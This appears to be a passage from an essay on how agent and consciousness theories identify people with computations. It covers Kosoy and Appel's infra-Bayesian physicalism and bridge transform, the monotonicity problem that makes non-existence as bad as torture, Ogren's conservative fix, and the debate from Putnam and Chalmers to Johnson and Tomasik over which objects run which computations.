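Keeping the boundary also lets a designer cheat. The device between agent and environment counts as part of the environment, so its feelings don't enter the score. A designer could put a second agent inside the device to do the work, however miserable it was, while the official agent lived in a pleasant world. In Mara's case, this would be like sending someone else into the freezing lake every morning and recording Mara's mood as she sat in an armchair. Thomas removes the device from his later models for this reason, but the same trick works in any model where the modeller can decide whose experience counts.

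### A person as a program

Kosoy and Appel wanted to correct a bias in agents that model the world through their own inputs. For such an agent, "if my camera goes black, the laws of physics will change" is a short hypothesis, because a black image is simple to describe. Throwing a towel over the camera would seem risky. It would not seem risky to an agent that starts from physics, because a towel on a camera is a complicated arrangement of atoms that the laws of nature don't single out.

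In this theory a person is a program that takes a history and returns an action. Mara waking up on a cold morning is her program running on the history that ends with that morning. She can exist in one place, in several or nowhere, depending on where the universe runs the program. Her goals take the form of a *loss function*, a utility function with the sign reversed, so lower is better. The loss depends on which computations the universe runs and on their results.

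Roughly, the universe runs a computation if something physical depends on the result. Suppose an observer doesn't know whether Mara's program returns "swim" or "bed" for a certain morning. The probability of wet footprints on the jetty is 0.9 if it returns "swim", and still 0.2 if it returns "bed", because a neighbour sometimes swims there. The difference is 0.7, so under the theory the probability that the universe is not running her program is at most 1 − 0.7 = 0.3. If the footprints were equally likely either way, they would be no evidence that the program runs. Kosoy and Appel call the general version of this calculation the *bridge transform*.

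The calculation only makes sense if the observer is uncertain about the result. Everyone knows what 2 + 2 is, so no physical evidence could show whether the universe is "running" that sum. The "infra-Bayesian" part of the theory handles this uncertainty. An ordinary Bayesian assigns one probability to each possibility, while an infra-Bayesian uses a set of probability distributions and judges each plan by its expected loss under the worst of them.

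The theory also includes a way to evaluate agents. It takes a goal as given and asks what loss would result if Mara's program followed some other policy, with policies drawn at random from a mixture that might favour simple ones. Her score is

−log₂(share of random policies that do at least as well as hers)

If one policy in 1,024 does at least as well as hers, she scores 10. If we reverse the sign of the goal, almost every policy does at least as well, and she scores nearly 0. A modeller who assumes that people are good at getting what they want could look for Mara's goal among those on which she scores well, which rules out the reversed goal. But a goal tailored to whatever she does would give her the highest possible score, so the modeller would also have to penalise such goals.

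A goal in this theory may refer to the agent itself, so "make me happy" is a different goal for Mara's program than for her neighbour's, whereas "make Alice happy" is the same goal for both. For a purely selfish agent, Kosoy and Appel suggest a loss calculated from every history the agent's copies live through. A history that breaks off early gets the loss of its worst possible continuation, and the overall loss is that of the copy with the lowest loss. If the universe ran two Maras, one by the stove and one under torture, the overall loss would depend only on the one by the stove.

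### Why non-existence comes out as the worst outcome

This strange treatment of copies follows from a rule called *monotonicity*, under which running more computations can never increase the loss, as long as their results stay the same. The rule is needed because physical facts can show that the universe runs a computation but can't show that it doesn't, since some detail too small to see might depend on the result. An agent that plans for the worst has to allow for that possibility.

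Kosoy illustrates the rule with an agent that has no memory and only two possible experiences, being in a red room and being in a green room. Suppose the red room is a torture chamber and the green room is pleasant, and that each experience, if it happens, is the agent's whole life. The middle column of the table gives invented losses like those most people would choose. The last column gives each case the highest loss among its own and those of all the cases that run everything it runs and more.

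| What the universe runs | Loss most people would choose | Loss under the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Green room only | −5 | 5 |
| Neither room | 0 | 10 |
| Both rooms | 5 | 5 |
| Red room only | 10 | 10 |

If neither room is running, the worst case is that the red room is running unseen, so the loss rises from 0 to 10, making non-existence exactly as bad as a life of torture. If only the green room is running, the worst case is that the red room is running too, so adding a torture chamber to a pleasant world makes no difference. Different numbers would give different ties, but no choice of numbers can make non-existence better than the red room. On a larger scale, the destruction of everything is always the worst outcome, and nobody can make things worse by creating a separate world, however horrible.

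A reader asked Kosoy how the framework could then model humans, who easily imagine things worse than death. She replied that she didn't know, and listed possibilities from the boring to the weird. Kosoy and Appel had already considered several in 2021. People may simply not be perfect physicalists, since nothing in our evolution required it. The formalism may be wrong. People who prefer death to torture may, in effect, give some probability to surviving death in some form. Or perhaps we should accept the rule and change our preferences.

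Reinterpreting a preference for death as doubt about death doesn't seem to fit the people who have that preference. Someone can be certain that death is the end and still prefer it to torture, often because it is the end. It is easier to believe that people are imperfect physicalists, but then the theory describes some other kind of mind. About a year later, Kosoy wrote that every solution she knew of still required accepting a strange philosophical conclusion.

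The original bridge transform keeps every possibility the evidence allows, including that the universe runs every computation. To fix this, Ogren published a *conservative* version in 2025 that starts from the possibilities in which the universe runs as little as the evidence permits. If nothing physical depends on what happens in the red room, the agent can conclude that nobody is in there. The loss for "neither room" can then stay at 0, and torture can be worse than nothing. Ogren proves that the results still meet the theory's conditions for a coherent hypothesis, and that applying the procedure to its own output changes nothing.

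Kosoy and Appel had considered a similar change in 2021 and described its drawback. In the original version, a more detailed picture of the world can only narrow earlier conclusions. Suppose an observer knows only the temperature of a computer room, which would be the same whatever Mara's program returned. Under the original theory, the observer concludes that the room may or may not be running her program. After measuring the voltages in the chips and finding that they depend on the program's result, the observer can conclude that it is. Under the conservative version, the observer first concludes that the room isn't running her program and then has to retract that conclusion. Kosoy and Appel expected that losing this property would interfere with learning in some way, but they did not prove it.

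Even with the repair, the theory doesn't supply the numbers in the middle column. If experiences are computations, the theory can help establish which experiences happen, but someone still has to specify that the red room is bad. Kosoy and Appel imagine a loss function for humans that depends on a "theory of people" implicit in our brains, which would capture everything people care about, including their feelings.

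### Which objects run which computations

If an encoding identifies a person with a computation, there must be a fact about which physical objects run that computation. Putnam argued in *Representation and Reality* (1988) that it is far too easy for an object to count as running one. Over four seconds, a simple machine might pass through the states A, B, A, B while a stone warming in the sun passes through four slightly different physical states. If we label the stone's first and third states "A" and its second and fourth "B", the stone has run the machine's program. With a longer list of labels, the stone would also have run the computation that Mara's brain performs in the lake, and on a computational theory of feeling it would have felt cold. Putnam, who had helped to found functionalism, presented this as a reason to reject it.

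In *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?* (1996), David Chalmers replied that running a program requires more than passing through the right sequence of states once. The object must also be one that would have continued correctly from the program's other states, and Putnam's labels for the stone don't establish that. Chalmers found that this condition alone is too weak, because a stone with a reliable clock and a dial inside it could meet it for any machine that takes no input. He therefore added that a computation like a brain's has states with many parts, each of which must correspond to a separate part of the object, and that those parts of the object must affect one another as the program specifies. A stone has nothing that corresponds to Mara's billions of neurons and their connections.

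This is a good answer to Putnam's stone, but it leaves the difficulty that Thomas found. Chalmers's conditions determine the pattern of cause and effect, and that pattern is the same whether we read a register in a computer as +5 or as −5. So we might use them to establish that a machine runs Mara's program and not a spreadsheet, and still not know whether warming up by the stove is good or bad for her. To settle that, a theory has to connect good and bad to something the register does. The reinforcement ratio is an attempt to do this. Thomas also needs his own condition to rule out the stone. He requires the link between physical properties and the quantities in the model to be fixed in advance, because if the link could vary at random, an unchanging object would count as any agent.

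The bridge transform has a related weakness. Its output depends on the beliefs it starts from, and if a hypothesis assumes the result of a computation, that result counts as physically present. Kosoy and Appel ask whether there is then any objective fact about which computations the universe runs. They suggest there may be, because an agent that has learned a result stores it in its brain, where it is a physical fact that other agents can recognise. They have not proved this.

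The theories also disagree about how many people a machine contains. Suppose engineers simulate Mara's worst morning on two identical chips running in step. Oesterheld adds up physical objects, so the second chip adds to the total. In infra-Bayesian physicalism, a computation either runs or doesn't, so the second chip changes nothing. In an agent-environment process, the answer depends on whether the modeller draws one boundary around both chips or one around each.

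Some people conclude that suffering can't be a computation. Michael Johnson, who works on theories of consciousness, argued in a 2017 essay that a shaken bag of popcorn has simulated someone being tortured under some interpretations but not others, so under a computational theory there is no definite answer about whether anyone suffered. He thinks suffering must be a physical property with one correct description, like mass. Chalmers's conditions rule out the popcorn, but Johnson's objection also applies to cases they don't settle, such as the two chips.

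Brian Tomasik accepts much of the complaint but concludes instead that there is no hidden fact about which systems suffer, and that we should give more weight to interpretations that are simple and fit what the system would do in other circumstances. The popcorn then counts for almost nothing, because nearly all of the torture has to be written into the interpretation. This rule works for comparing popcorn with brains, but the weights depend on which language we use to measure simplicity. Two people who agreed about every atom in a machine running Mara's morning could still disagree about how much suffering it contained.
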